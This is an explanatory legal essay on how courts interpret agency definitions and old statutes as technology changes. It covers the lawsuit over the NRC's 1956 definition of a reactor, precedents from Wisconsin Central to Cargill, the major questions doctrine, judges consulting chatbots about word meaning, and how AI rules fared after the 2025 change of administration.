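Challenging an entire rule is harder than challenging a particular use of it. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), gun owners and sellers sued over a 2022 rule that treated some kits for making guns at home as firearms. The government had not yet applied the rule to them, and the Court treated their suit as a claim that the rule conflicted with the statute on its face. Because the statute plainly reached at least some of the kits, the Court rejected the claim by seven votes to two and left disputes about other kits for later cases. In dissent, Justice Alito objected to using such a demanding test for challenges to agency rules.

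### The 1956 definition of a reactor

Congress passed its first atomic energy statute in 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb. It required a licence for "any equipment or device capable of making use of fissionable material". By 1954 Congress wanted private companies to develop nuclear power, and it replaced the statute with the Atomic Energy Act, which is still in force. The 1954 Act requires a licence for a "utilization facility". Apart from atomic weapons, this means any equipment that the Commission has "determined by rule" to meet one of two tests:

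- The security test asks whether the device can use nuclear fuel "in such quantity as to be of significance to the common defense and security".
- The safety test asks whether it can use the fuel "in such manner as to affect the health and safety of the public".

In January 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, whose licensing work passed to the NRC in the 1970s, issued a rule defining "utilization facility" as "any nuclear reactor", except those built mainly to make plutonium or uranium-233, which need a licence under a different category. The definition is still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

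On December 30, 2024, Texas, Utah and the reactor developer Last Energy sued the NRC in a federal trial court in Texas. Utility Dive reported that they wanted the court to exempt Last Energy's 20-megawatt design and the states' research reactors, and to make the NRC write a more flexible definition. Louisiana, Florida, Arizona's legislature and two more developers, Deep Fission and Valar Atomics, joined in April 2025. According to the State of Texas' *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Vacatur* (2025), Last Energy seals its reactor inside steel walls a foot thick, Deep Fission plans to put its reactor a mile underground, and Texas A&M University has a five-watt teaching reactor.

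The plaintiffs rely heavily on the Atomic Energy Commission's own papers. In spring 1954, while Congress was still working on the bill, the Commission welcomed the narrower definitions in a draft statement because it saw no need to license "certain small reactors". That November, a staff task force noted that being able to use nuclear material was no longer enough to make a device a utilization facility. For the related category of production facilities, it proposed that a device able to make less than 100 grams of material a year need no licence, since a weapon took at least two kilograms. The Commission dropped that threshold in the following months and settled on "any nuclear reactor". In an internal paper, it said only that it had based the definitions on health, safety and national security. The plaintiffs say it gave no reasons in the Federal Register.

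### Did the Commission have to leave anything out?

The plaintiffs argue that Congress must have intended its change in wording to have an effect. The 1946 law covered every device that could use nuclear material, and in 1954 Congress added tests of quantity and manner, but the plaintiffs say the Commission carried on as if nothing had changed. They accept that the Commission could decide where to set the threshold, by size, fuel, safety features or distance from towns, but argue that it had to set one.

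In May 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave its answer in the preamble to a proposed rule, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). It argues that every reactor meets both the security test and the safety test, although meeting one would be enough. On security, the Department of Energy requires controls on as little as one gram of uranium-235, the NRC requires them above one kilogram, and any reactor licensed under the new rule would need more than a kilogram to run. On safety, any chain reaction produces radiation, and an uncontrolled one can raise temperature and pressure very quickly. The NRC adds that it has licensed research reactors of only a few watts for decades.

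The word "capable" supports the NRC's case, because the Act covers what a device could do, and a well-designed reactor might still do harm if someone mishandled it. The argument about grams of uranium is less convincing. A company needs a separate licence for its nuclear fuel whether or not its reactor counts as a utilization facility, as the congressional committee behind the 1954 Act pointed out when it explained that some facilities would be exempt. Strict controls on small amounts of fuel therefore do not show that every machine using the fuel needs its own licence.

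The Atomic Energy Commission's papers are ambiguous too. Its officials told Congress that the bill would give them the authority, or the "flexibility", to exclude minor devices, which sounds more like permission than a duty. In 2024 Congress directed the NRC to develop ways of licensing microreactors under the Act's section on commercial licences, so it seems to have assumed that such reactors needed a licence. That weighs against the plaintiffs' claim that Congress never approved the 1956 definition.

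The plaintiffs' stronger argument is that the Commission did not explain its rule when it adopted it in 1956. The Act expressly leaves the decision to the Commission, so a court would probably ask whether the Commission chose reasonably within its power. Under the Chenery principle, judges would look for the reasons it gave in 1956, and the reasons the NRC published seventy years later would come too late to support the old rule. The delegation gave the Commission more freedom, but it also made the lack of explanation a legal weakness. If Congress had listed the covered devices itself, the Commission would have had no choice to explain.

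Even if the plaintiffs show that the rule was unlawful, it isn't obvious what the court should do. As the Commission noted in August 1954, no device is a utilization facility until the Commission determines that it is one. If a judge voided the definition, even large nuclear plants would stop being utilization facilities until the NRC wrote a new rule. *VanDerStok* also makes it harder to void the whole definition, because conventional power stations plainly meet the statutory tests. The plaintiffs avoid that problem by asking for a ruling on their own reactors, but a judge would then be making a decision that Congress gave to the Commission.

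### Is it too late, and is it the right court?

The plaintiffs argue that *Corner Post* makes their suit timely. Last Energy was founded in 2019 and the other two developers in 2023, so the 1956 rule cannot have injured any of them more than six years before they sued. The states point to their recent plans for small reactors. Texas, Utah and Florida also cite the recurring cost of keeping licences for university reactors. That argument is less certain because universities have long paid such costs.

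In March 2025 the NRC asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was meritless and in the wrong court, according to Law360's *State of Texas et al v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2024). If the Hobbs Act applies, the challenge belonged in a court of appeals and the deadline passed long ago. The plaintiffs reply that the Hobbs Act covers the NRC's "orders" and that a rule is not an order. They also say that the relevant section covers only rules about "the activities of licensees", whereas this definition determines who needs a licence. Their first reply looks weak, because that section expressly lists rulemaking among the proceedings it covers. The second is better, though it seems in tension with their complaint about what the definition costs universities that already hold licences.

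If the plaintiffs lose on this point, each could still petition the NRC to change the definition and challenge a refusal within 60 days. After *McLaughlin*, a developer could also build without a licence and contest the definition when the government took it to court, but few investors would fund an unlicensed reactor.

### Where the case stands

Negotiations began in 2025. ExchangeMonitor's *Lawsuit challenging NRC's SMR licensing paused until September* (2025) reported that on June 30 Judge Jeremy Kernodle extended a pause in the case until September 29, after the parties told him they had identified options for an agreed outcome. In a May 23 order, the president had told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and create a process for licensing small reactors in large numbers, which probably made a settlement look easier. No ruling or settlement appears to have followed by early December 2026,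 though the press often doesn't report steps in trial courts.

The proposal of May 2026 gives the developers much of what they wanted without conceding the legal point. The NRC considered commenters' request to exclude some reactors from the definition and decided against it. Instead, it proposed a faster licence, aiming to decide within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application. To qualify, a developer would have to keep the reactor's fuel below ten metric tons and show that even an accident would expose people outside the site to no more than a set dose of radiation.

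In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), officials from nine states and the District of Columbia called this too lax and insisted that the NRC cannot change the Act's definition of "utilization facility" by rulemaking. Texas and the developers agree that it cannot, but they think the 1956 rule did change the definition by covering too much.

The presidential order set November 23, 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. The rule was apparently still pending in late October, since *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026) described a rule on the use of government test data as the first major change completed under the order. If the final version repeats the 1956 definition with the NRC's new reasons, the missing explanation will matter much less for reactors licensed under it, but opponents will also have a new rule to challenge. Under D.C. Circuit doctrine, an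 agency that seriously reconsiders an old position and reaffirms it can restart the time for suing over it.

Meanwhile, Last Energy has moved ahead through the Department of Energy, which approved the safety analysis for the company's pilot reactor at a Texas A&M site in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026). A readiness review is the last step before the department can authorise the reactor to operate. The approval does not settle whether the company's commercial reactors would need NRC licences.

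### The same dispute over an AI model

Suppose Congress tells an agency in 2027 to define "frontier model" by regulation, and the agency covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. By the 2060s a small firm might use that much computing to train a model that only plans railway timetables. The firm could argue, as Last Energy does, that Congress was worried about danger and the rule covers something harmless. The agency would have a good defence because Congress delegated the definition to it, but the firm could still sue within six years of the rule first affecting it, unless Congress had set a shorter deadline.

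The agency would be in a much better position than the NRC if it had explained in 2027 why it included specialised models. The Atomic Energy Commission had little reason in 1956 to expect that courts would demand such an explanation, because judges began to insist on detailed reasons only in the late 1960s. If the Commission had recorded why it rejected its staff's 100-gram limit for production facilities, which was much like a compute threshold, the NRC could at least have cited some reasoning from the time.

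An express delegation does have one clear advantage when a definition turns out to be too narrow: the agency can widen it without a new statute. SHINE Medical Technologies designed a device that uses a particle accelerator to drive nuclear reactions and cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, so it was not a "nuclear reactor". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Definition of a Utilization Facility* (2014) proposed to add the device to the definition by rule, and the Code now identifies it by the docket number of SHINE's licence application.

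## What happens to old legal words when the technology changes?

Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, most old statutes do not leave their definitions to an agency, so when a new machine appears, a judge has to decide whether the old word covers it. American courts generally hold that a word keeps the meaning it had when Congress enacted the statute, but can apply to things invented later.

### Fixed meanings and new applications

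In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court kept to the original meaning of an old statute but recognized that this meaning could cover new technology. A 1937 law taxes railway workers' pay, defined as "any form of money remuneration", and the government wanted to tax the stock options that railways had begun to give their staff. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion, reprinted by FindLaw, concluded that "money" in 1937 meant a medium of exchange. Few people use stock to buy things, so the options weren't taxable. But Gorsuch had no doubt that wages paid by electronic transfer would count, even if such transfers were uncommon in 1937, because they are a new way of paying people in a medium of exchange.

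Four justices dissented, including Justice Breyer, who pointed out that a worker can't hand a paycheck to a grocer either, and that about half of these railways' employees had their shares sold at once and the cash paid into their bank accounts. The answer depended on how broadly the justices described the 1937 meaning of "money". Limiting it to coins and notes would exempt electronic wages, but Gorsuch thought the government's reading, anything with a cash value, would cover baseball cards and snow globes.

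In *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), the old meaning of a statute's words was broader than the modern one. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes courts enforce agreements to send disputes to private arbitrators, but exempts the "contracts of employment" of transport workers. A trucking company argued that its drivers were independent contractors and so had no such contracts. Mann's *Justices uphold arbitration exemption for transportation workers* describes how Justice Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court, used dictionaries, court decisions and statutes from the period to show that "employment" in 1925 meant more or less the same as "work", so the exemption covered the drivers. Justice Ginsburg agreed, but added that Congress may also design a statute to govern changing circumstances. A judge could reasonably say that of almost any AI statute, since its drafters know that the technology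 is changing.

### Old words and new machines

| Law | Words in dispute | New thing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocall law, 1991 | "random or sequential number generator" | Automatic texts to stored numbers | Not covered (Supreme Court, 2021) |
| Robocall law, 1991 | "artificial or prerecorded voice" | Voices generated by AI | Covered (FCC, 2024) |
| Gun Control Act, 1968 | "weapon" | Kits for making a gun at home | Some covered (Supreme Court, 2025) |
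| Machine-gun law, 1934 | "single function of the trigger" | Bump stocks | Not covered (Supreme Court, 2024) |
| Video privacy law, 1988 | "video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials" | Video on websites | Supreme Court case argued in October 2026 |
| Telecommunications Act, 1996 | "information service" | Broadband internet access | Covered (Sixth Circuit, 2025) |
| Vehicle safety rules | "driver" | Self-driving system | Covered (agency letter, 2016) |

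The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", which Congress defined as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and dial them. Facebook kept Noah Duguid's number in a database and repeatedly texted him about logins to an account, although he had never had one. Duguid argued that the words about the generator applied only to "produce", so the Act covered any system that stored numbers and dialled them. The Supreme Court held that those words applied to "store" as well, according to the official summary in Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Congress had worried about machines that dialled emergency lines at random or tied up all of a business's lines at once, and Duguid's reading would have covered almost every modern mobile phone. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Sotomayor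 thought this would take a chainsaw to a problem for which Congress had chosen a scalpel. Duguid also warned that number generators were a "senescent technology" that would soon be out of date. The Court replied that it could not rewrite the statute to update it.

The same statute separately restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, after a robocall imitating President Biden reached voters in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial". After *McLaughlin*, a trial judge does not have to accept that ruling, but it would be hard to argue that a cloned voice is natural. Congress had described what the person answering the phone hears without specifying how a machine must produce it.

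The Gun Control Act covers any "weapon" that can fire a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or can readily be converted to do so. In *VanDerStok* the Supreme Court considered a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which a buyer can turn into a pistol in about 20 minutes with common tools. It reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured object for an unfinished one if its purpose is obvious. The New Republic's *The Supreme Court's Illusory Consensus on Ghost Guns* recounts Gorsuch's example of a friend who talks about the table he just bought at IKEA, though it still needs hours of assembly. The statute also treats starter guns as weapons, although they need conversion work before they can fire a bullet.

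The ruling is narrower than the IKEA example suggests, because the Court asked only whether the statute reached some kits. A kit that takes many hours and specialised tools to finish might still not count as a "weapon". *Update on VanDerStok "Deference"* (2025), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, criticises the Court's test as impossibly deferential and reports that government lawyers are now asking courts to use it in other cases.

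The 1934 federal machine-gun law covers guns that fire more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a rifle slide back and forth with its own recoil, so that the trigger keeps hitting the shooter's finger and the rifle fires at close to the rate of a machine gun. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun, because the trigger moves again for every shot. Justice Alito agreed, although he had little doubt that the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no real difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He suggested that Congress could amend the law.

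### Cassettes, broadband and drivers

Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988, after a newspaper published the rental history of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. The act forbids a "video tape service provider" to disclose what its customers watch without their consent. It defines these providers to include businesses that deliver "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". In 2012 a federal judge in California held that Hulu's streaming service could be covered, reasoning that "similar" referred to the video content and not to the way it reached the viewer. Without the words "or similar audio visual materials", the law would probably have become obsolete when people stopped using cassettes.

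Courts now disagree about who counts as a "consumer" under the Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA). Michael Salazar signed up for an online newsletter from 247Sports.com, a Paramount website that also posts free video clips, and he accuses Paramount of passing his viewing history to Facebook. The statute protects any subscriber of "goods or services" from a video tape service provider. Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take On Definition of Consumer Under VPPA* quotes the question as whether that phrase means all of the provider's goods and services or only the audiovisual ones. The Sixth Circuit chose the narrower reading and ruled against Salazar because he had subscribed to a newsletter. Federal appeals courts are split two to two.

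*Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports that at the hearing on October 14, 2026, Justice Kagan called the law's wording "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer that companies could simply ask for consent. Justice Alito asked why so many lower court judges had rejected Salazar's "very literal" interpretation. Paramount argues that a free sports news site is a completely different business from renting out cassettes. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought Salazar was likely to win, though with possible limits, while Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* emphasized several justices' fear of a flood of lawsuits. A decision should come by early July 2027.

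Internet access has given courts more trouble than any of these. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes a "telecommunications service", which carries the user's information unchanged, from an "information service", which offers a "capability" for retrieving, storing or processing information. The first is strictly regulated, like the telephone network, and the second is largely exempt from that regulation. Broadband does some of both. In 2015 the FCC classified it as a telecommunications service to support its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*, the agency reversed itself in 2018 and again in 2024, and courts had upheld its earlier changes of classification under Chevron deference.

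The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the Sixth Circuit ended the cycle in January 2025 by holding that broadband is an information service and that the FCC must treat it as one. The court's main reason was that providers offer customers the capability to retrieve information, even when other companies store it. The full court refused to rehear the case, and in August 2025, Law360 reported, public interest groups called the ruling "spectacularly wrong" but decided not to take it to the Supreme Court. A future FCC that wants net neutrality rules will probably need the Supreme Court to rule differently or Congress to pass a new law.

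Sometimes an agency stretches the meaning of its own words and nobody sues. Federal vehicle safety rules define a "driver" as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system". Google wanted to build a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration how the rules would apply. The agency replied in February 2016 that for this design it would treat the self-driving system as the driver, because it made more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

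The agency told Google, however, that it could not interpret away the braking standard's requirement for a foot-operated control, so Google would have to seek an exemption or a new rule. In 2022 the agency amended its crash protection standards to accommodate vehicles without driving controls. No court seems to have reviewed the agency's reading of "driver", and it might not have survived review. Under *Kisor* a judge would first ask whether the definition was genuinely ambiguous, and it describes an occupant seated behind the steering controls, which software is not.

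### Which wording lasted?

The old legal words that covered new technology mostly described what a thing does or how it affects people, such as paying someone, firing a bullet or sounding like a human voice. The words that did not cover it described a mechanism, such as a number generator, the movement of a trigger or a brake worked by foot. Words for a medium, such as "video cassette tapes", covered newer media only where Congress had added a broader phrase. By this measure, a compute threshold for AI models describes a mechanism, because it counts the arithmetic used in training rather than describing what the model can do.

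Lawyers take only doubtful cases as far as the Supreme Court, so a few famous ones cannot prove that functional wording always lasts, and there are clear counterexamples. In 1919 Congress made it a federal crime to take a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines, and defined the term to include "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". That describes an aeroplane quite well, but in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had transported a stolen one, because the statute listed cars, trucks and motorcycles and the word "vehicle" made people think of something that moves on land. Justice Holmes thought a criminal law should give fair warning in language ordinary people understand.

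The 1996 telecommunications definitions are also functional, and their wording has not changed. But two of them fit broadband, so the FCC could switch broadband between them as long as courts deferred to it. A functional definition may cover a new technology and still give the wrong answer, or no settled answer, if Congress has written another that fits about as well.

A narrow definition can be a sensible choice. Congress may have wanted to restrict only the machines it knew, and a business can more easily check whether it owns a number generator than whether its equipment is intrusive. A definition based on what a technology does also covers more products as that function becomes common. An AI law about any software that "makes decisions" might cover a few hundred products when Congress passes it and nearly every product a generation later. Judges who find that result absurd may interpret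 the words more narrowly.

### Major questions

Even when a statute's broad wording plainly fits a new problem, courts applying the major questions doctrine look for clear authorisation from Congress before they let an agency decide a matter of vast economic or political significance. An early example is *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The 1938 food and drug statute, as amended, covers products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration concluded that nicotine did this and began to regulate cigarettes. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The agency had long denied having such power, and Congress had passed separate tobacco laws on the assumption that it had none.

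*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) was the first Supreme Court majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine". The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to base certain limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". Earlier limits had rested on ways to make each plant run more cleanly, but in 2015 the EPA set limits that assumed electricity production would shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court held, six to three, that a rarely used section of an old statute did not clearly allow the agency to restructure the country's electricity supply. It also noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress uses broad words so that an agency can deal with new and large problems.

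In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Court was similarly sceptical of a president's claim to power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of goods in an emergency, and President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. The Court held by six votes to three that the statute did not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts observed that no earlier president had found that power in it. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him in relying on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result using ordinary tools of interpretation.

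The Supreme Court has not settled whether the major questions doctrine applies to national security and foreign policy, and the answer could matter a great deal for AI. Gluck's *A year after Loper Bright* describes a 2025 opinion in which Justice Kavanaugh argued that it should not apply there, because Congress often gives the president wide discretion in those areas. In the tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts and the two justices with him rejected such an exception, while Kavanaugh repeated his argument in a dissent that Justices Thomas and Alito joined, so neither side had a majority. An administration that wanted to use an old statute to restrict exports or training of AI models would therefore have a reason to call the restriction a security measure.

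Under the major questions doctrine, what Congress does later can also change what an old statute allows. Baum found in *The Major Questions Doctrine and Post-Enactment Legislative History* that the Supreme Court has used rejected bills and later remarks by legislators as evidence against claims of executive power, although textualist judges usually dismiss such material as almost worthless. When the Court struck down President Biden's cancellation of student debt in 2023, it cited an earlier remark by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that the president could not do this alone.

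Justice Gorsuch defends the practice of citing failed bills against an agency as a way to find out whether a question is major, and Justice Barrett defends it as ordinary context. Baum rejects both defences, arguing that the first step, deciding whether a question is major, often decides the case. He also warns that the practice discourages presidents from asking Congress for power, since a refusal may count against them in court. If Congress votes down a bill in 2027 that would let an agency block the release of dangerous models, a developer in 2050 could cite that vote against an agency that claims the same power under an older statute.

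Congress can still give an agency a large power in plain terms. An agency that uses the power soon after the statute passes is also safer than one that first claims it decades later, because in all three cases the Court counted long disuse or an earlier denial against the government.

### What did "agent" mean in 2026?

A judge in 2050 who applies the fixed-meaning rule to an AI law from 2026 will have to find out how people used its words that year. If the law defines a word, the judge starts with the definition, but may also have to find out what the words in the definition meant in 2026.

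Courts traditionally look up disputed words in dictionaries, but dictionaries are a poor guide to AI terms. An entry for "agent" will list a person who acts for someone else, a spy and a chemical substance, and perhaps a newer software sense. Combining the definitions of "frontier" and "model" does not give the meaning of "frontier model". In the railway case, Justice Breyer complained about a war of 1930s dictionaries, which the majority won, and doubted that it could settle what "money" covered.

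Other laws and decisions of the time often help more. In *Wisconsin Central* the majority pointed to the tax code of 1939, which distinguished "money" from "stock", and to a 1938 tax regulation that listed salaries, wages, fees and bonuses as taxable but never suggested that stock was. A judge in 2050 could compare AI statutes from the 2020s in the same way. If several of them distinguish "deploying" a model from using it inside the company, a statute that uses only the word "deploy" probably does not cover internal use. Agency preambles from those years would be evidence too.

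Some judges search large collections of text to see how a word is used. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a man "carries" a firearm if he keeps it in the locked glove compartment of his truck. Breyer, writing for the majority, had newspaper databases searched for sentences with "carry", "vehicle" and "weapon", and estimated from a sample that perhaps more than a third referred to guns carried in a car. Linguists have since built balanced collections, called corpora, in which a researcher can draw a random sample of a word's uses, sort them by meaning and count them. Anyone can repeat the search to check the result. But how often a word is used in a particular way doesn't determine what it means. Newspapers mention robins more often than emus, but both are birds. A count of "agent" in the general press of 2026 would turn up many estate agents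 and federal agents, which would be little help in working out what the word means in an AI statute.

Courts tend to follow specialists' usage when Congress was writing about their field and borrowed their term. In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the Supreme Court read "working conditions" as specialists in industrial pay used the phrase, to mean hazards and surroundings but not the time of day. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), by contrast, it held that tomatoes were taxable as vegetables because people served them with dinner, although botanists call them fruit.

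AI laws seem to use words in their technical sense, but specialists disagree about what that sense is. A standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which includes a thermostat. Companies in 2026 mostly use the word for systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. "Deploy" can mean release to the public or any use in real work, including a company's own research. "Frontier model" is ambiguous in a different way. If it means the most capable models of the day, its meaning could stay fixed while it applied to new models each year, much as "money" came to include electronic pay. If it means models about as capable as those of 2026, it might cover nearly every model on sale in 2050.

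### Asking a language model

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, has proposed using AI chatbots as another source of evidence about what words mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's garden. A child was hurt on it, and the landscaper asked his insurer to defend him in the lawsuit that followed. The trial court treated the case as a question of whether the work was "landscaping". The appeals court decided it on another ground, but Newsom wrote separately that dictionaries had left him unsure, so he had put the question to ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Both gave answers supporting the view that installing the trampoline could be landscaping.

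Newsom suggested that judges might use a chatbot's answers alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation, not that a chatbot should decide cases. He argued that language models learn from enormous amounts of everyday writing, can take context into account, and are cheap to consult, and that a judge can publish the exact question. He conceded that models sometimes produce false information and underrepresent people who write little online, and that a party might shop for a favourable prompt or try to influence what a model learns.

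Judge Newsom consulted language models again a few months later in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), where a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier and received a longer sentence for having "physically restrained" him. The court had to uphold the sentence under precedent. Dictionaries define the two words separately, so Newsom asked three models what the whole phrase meant, ten times each. The answers differed in wording but agreed on a core idea, a limit on someone's movement by physical means. The small differences reassured him, because thirty ordinary people would not answer identically either.

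Researchers have tested how far to trust language models' answers about the ordinary meaning of words. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams (2024) asked an OpenAI model whether objects such as bicycles and skateboards were "vehicles", repeated each question 100 times and compared the results with a survey of more than 2,800 English speakers. Some ways of asking failed and one worked fairly well, so they urged caution but saw promise. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) was more critical. It found that leading models did not accurately track ordinary people's understanding, and that their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question, the choice of model and the way Choi extracted a judgment from the output. He suspected the cause was the later stages of training, in which companies adjust a model to be helpful. *Not Ready for the Bench*,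 by Purushothama and colleagues (2025), also found that changing the question's format could reverse a model's conclusion, and that models' agreement with human judgments was weak to moderate.

Those results cast doubt on Newsom's thirty answers, because he asked the same question each time. Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary, but it doesn't show whether another fair question would have produced a different answer. The tests used models that companies have since replaced, and stronger ones may well be more consistent. Better models would not remove another objection, raised by critics such as the former judge Thomas Lee and the linguist Jesse Egbert. A chatbot gives a conclusion about usage without the examples behind it, while a corpus lets the other side examine every sentence.

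A judge in 2050 who asks a new language model what "agent" meant in 2026 could get an answer that mixes in later senses, because the model will have learned from more than two decades of later writing. The judge could instead ask a model from 2026, if one has been preserved, or a model that researchers have trained only on text written before the law passed. But a preserved commercial model would come from one of the companies the law regulates, and that company would have decided how the model answers questions about frontier models. A collection of text from 2026 would also include a lot of machine-generated writing.

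Using a later model as a research assistant would probably be safer. It could search the hearings, comments, preambles, technical papers and news reports of the 2020s, sort every use of "deploy" by meaning and give the judge the list. Both parties could then check the documents and dispute the sorting, as they already can with a corpus. The evidence would still depend on what people in the 2020s wrote down, and they may have written very little about a phrase that everyone thought too obvious to explain.

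## What happens to an AI rule when the presidency changes hands?

Six presidential inaugurations will take place between December 2026 and 2050, and an AI rule must remain in effect through all of them for a judge in 2050 to interpret it. A new president can cancel an executive order with a signature, while repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. Guidance and agency rules fall between the two in difficulty. An administration can also keep a rule's text but reject its preamble, which leaves a later judge with two official accounts of what the text means.

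### From a signature to an act of Congress

President Trump's return to office on January 20, 2025 put most of these instruments to the test.

| Instrument | What a new administration must do | Example | Time taken after January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Sign another order | 2023 order on AI | Same day |
| Guidance | Publish a withdrawal | Circulars on credit algorithms | Under four months |
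| Interim final rule | Issue a new rule with reasons, sometimes without inviting comment first | January 2025 rule on AI chip exports | Four months to abandon, 22 to rescind |
| Final rule | Go through notice and comment and give reasons | Credit rule on discriminatory effects | 18 months until the change took effect |
| Statute | Persuade both houses of Congress | Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 | Unchanged |

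President Biden's October 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to make developers report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation to make that reporting permanent, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order. HHS had completed its rule on patient care decision support tools, so that rule stayed in force even though its preamble cites the same order.

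The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, a step it called "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Two of the documents were circulars explaining that a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific reasons even if an algorithm made the decision, and can't just tick the nearest reason on a standard form. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists one, a 2022 circular on credit decisions "based on complex algorithms". Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the other, a 2023 circular on the bureau's sample forms.

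The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, and the withdrawal changed neither. A judge could still agree with the circulars, but the bureau no longer endorses them.

Guidance can change direction several times in a few years. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the first Trump administration finalised a CFPB policy on "abusive" practices in 2020, the bureau rescinded it and adopted another in 2023, and the second Trump administration repealed that one. The 2025 withdrawal drew on the principles of an order on guidance from Trump's first term, which Biden had revoked. LexBlog quotes the bureau as calling those principles "no less salient today". A year later the bureau also rescinded lending guidance from 2020 (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026).

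Old guidance may also become hard to find. Berry (2026) reported in *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* that the bureau had quietly removed more than a decade of consumer guidance and public records from its website. The algorithm circulars are safer than most because the bureau also printed them in the Federal Register.

### The chip rule nobody enforced

In the last week of the Biden administration, Commerce published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for exporting advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training). It was an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented. Agencies usually need a special reason to do that, but the export control statute lets Commerce skip advance notice and comment, as its Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Extension of the Suspension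 of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). That document extends the suspension of another export rule, which Commerce issued in September 2025 and suspended within weeks.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission did not take effect until November 19, 2026.

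For eighteen months, then, the Code contained a rule that Commerce had promised not to enforce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined Commerce's position in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Commerce told GAO that its press release had only begun the rescission and that the rule remained in the Code. In one published version of the release, Commerce "announced" a rescission, and in the other it "initiated" one. GAO concluded that the promise not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

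An exporter who skipped a required licence in that period had a press release to rely on, but no statutory protection like the one for lenders. A later administration might have brought a case, though the exporter would have had a strong argument that it lacked fair warning. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether some parts of the AI Diffusion Rule still applied, because Commerce had used them to codify its earlier guidance.

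The replacement, also an interim final rule, drops most of the old one, including the control on model weights. It keeps a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of one control on foreign-made products. It also requires a licence to supply chips to data centres abroad that sell large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries.

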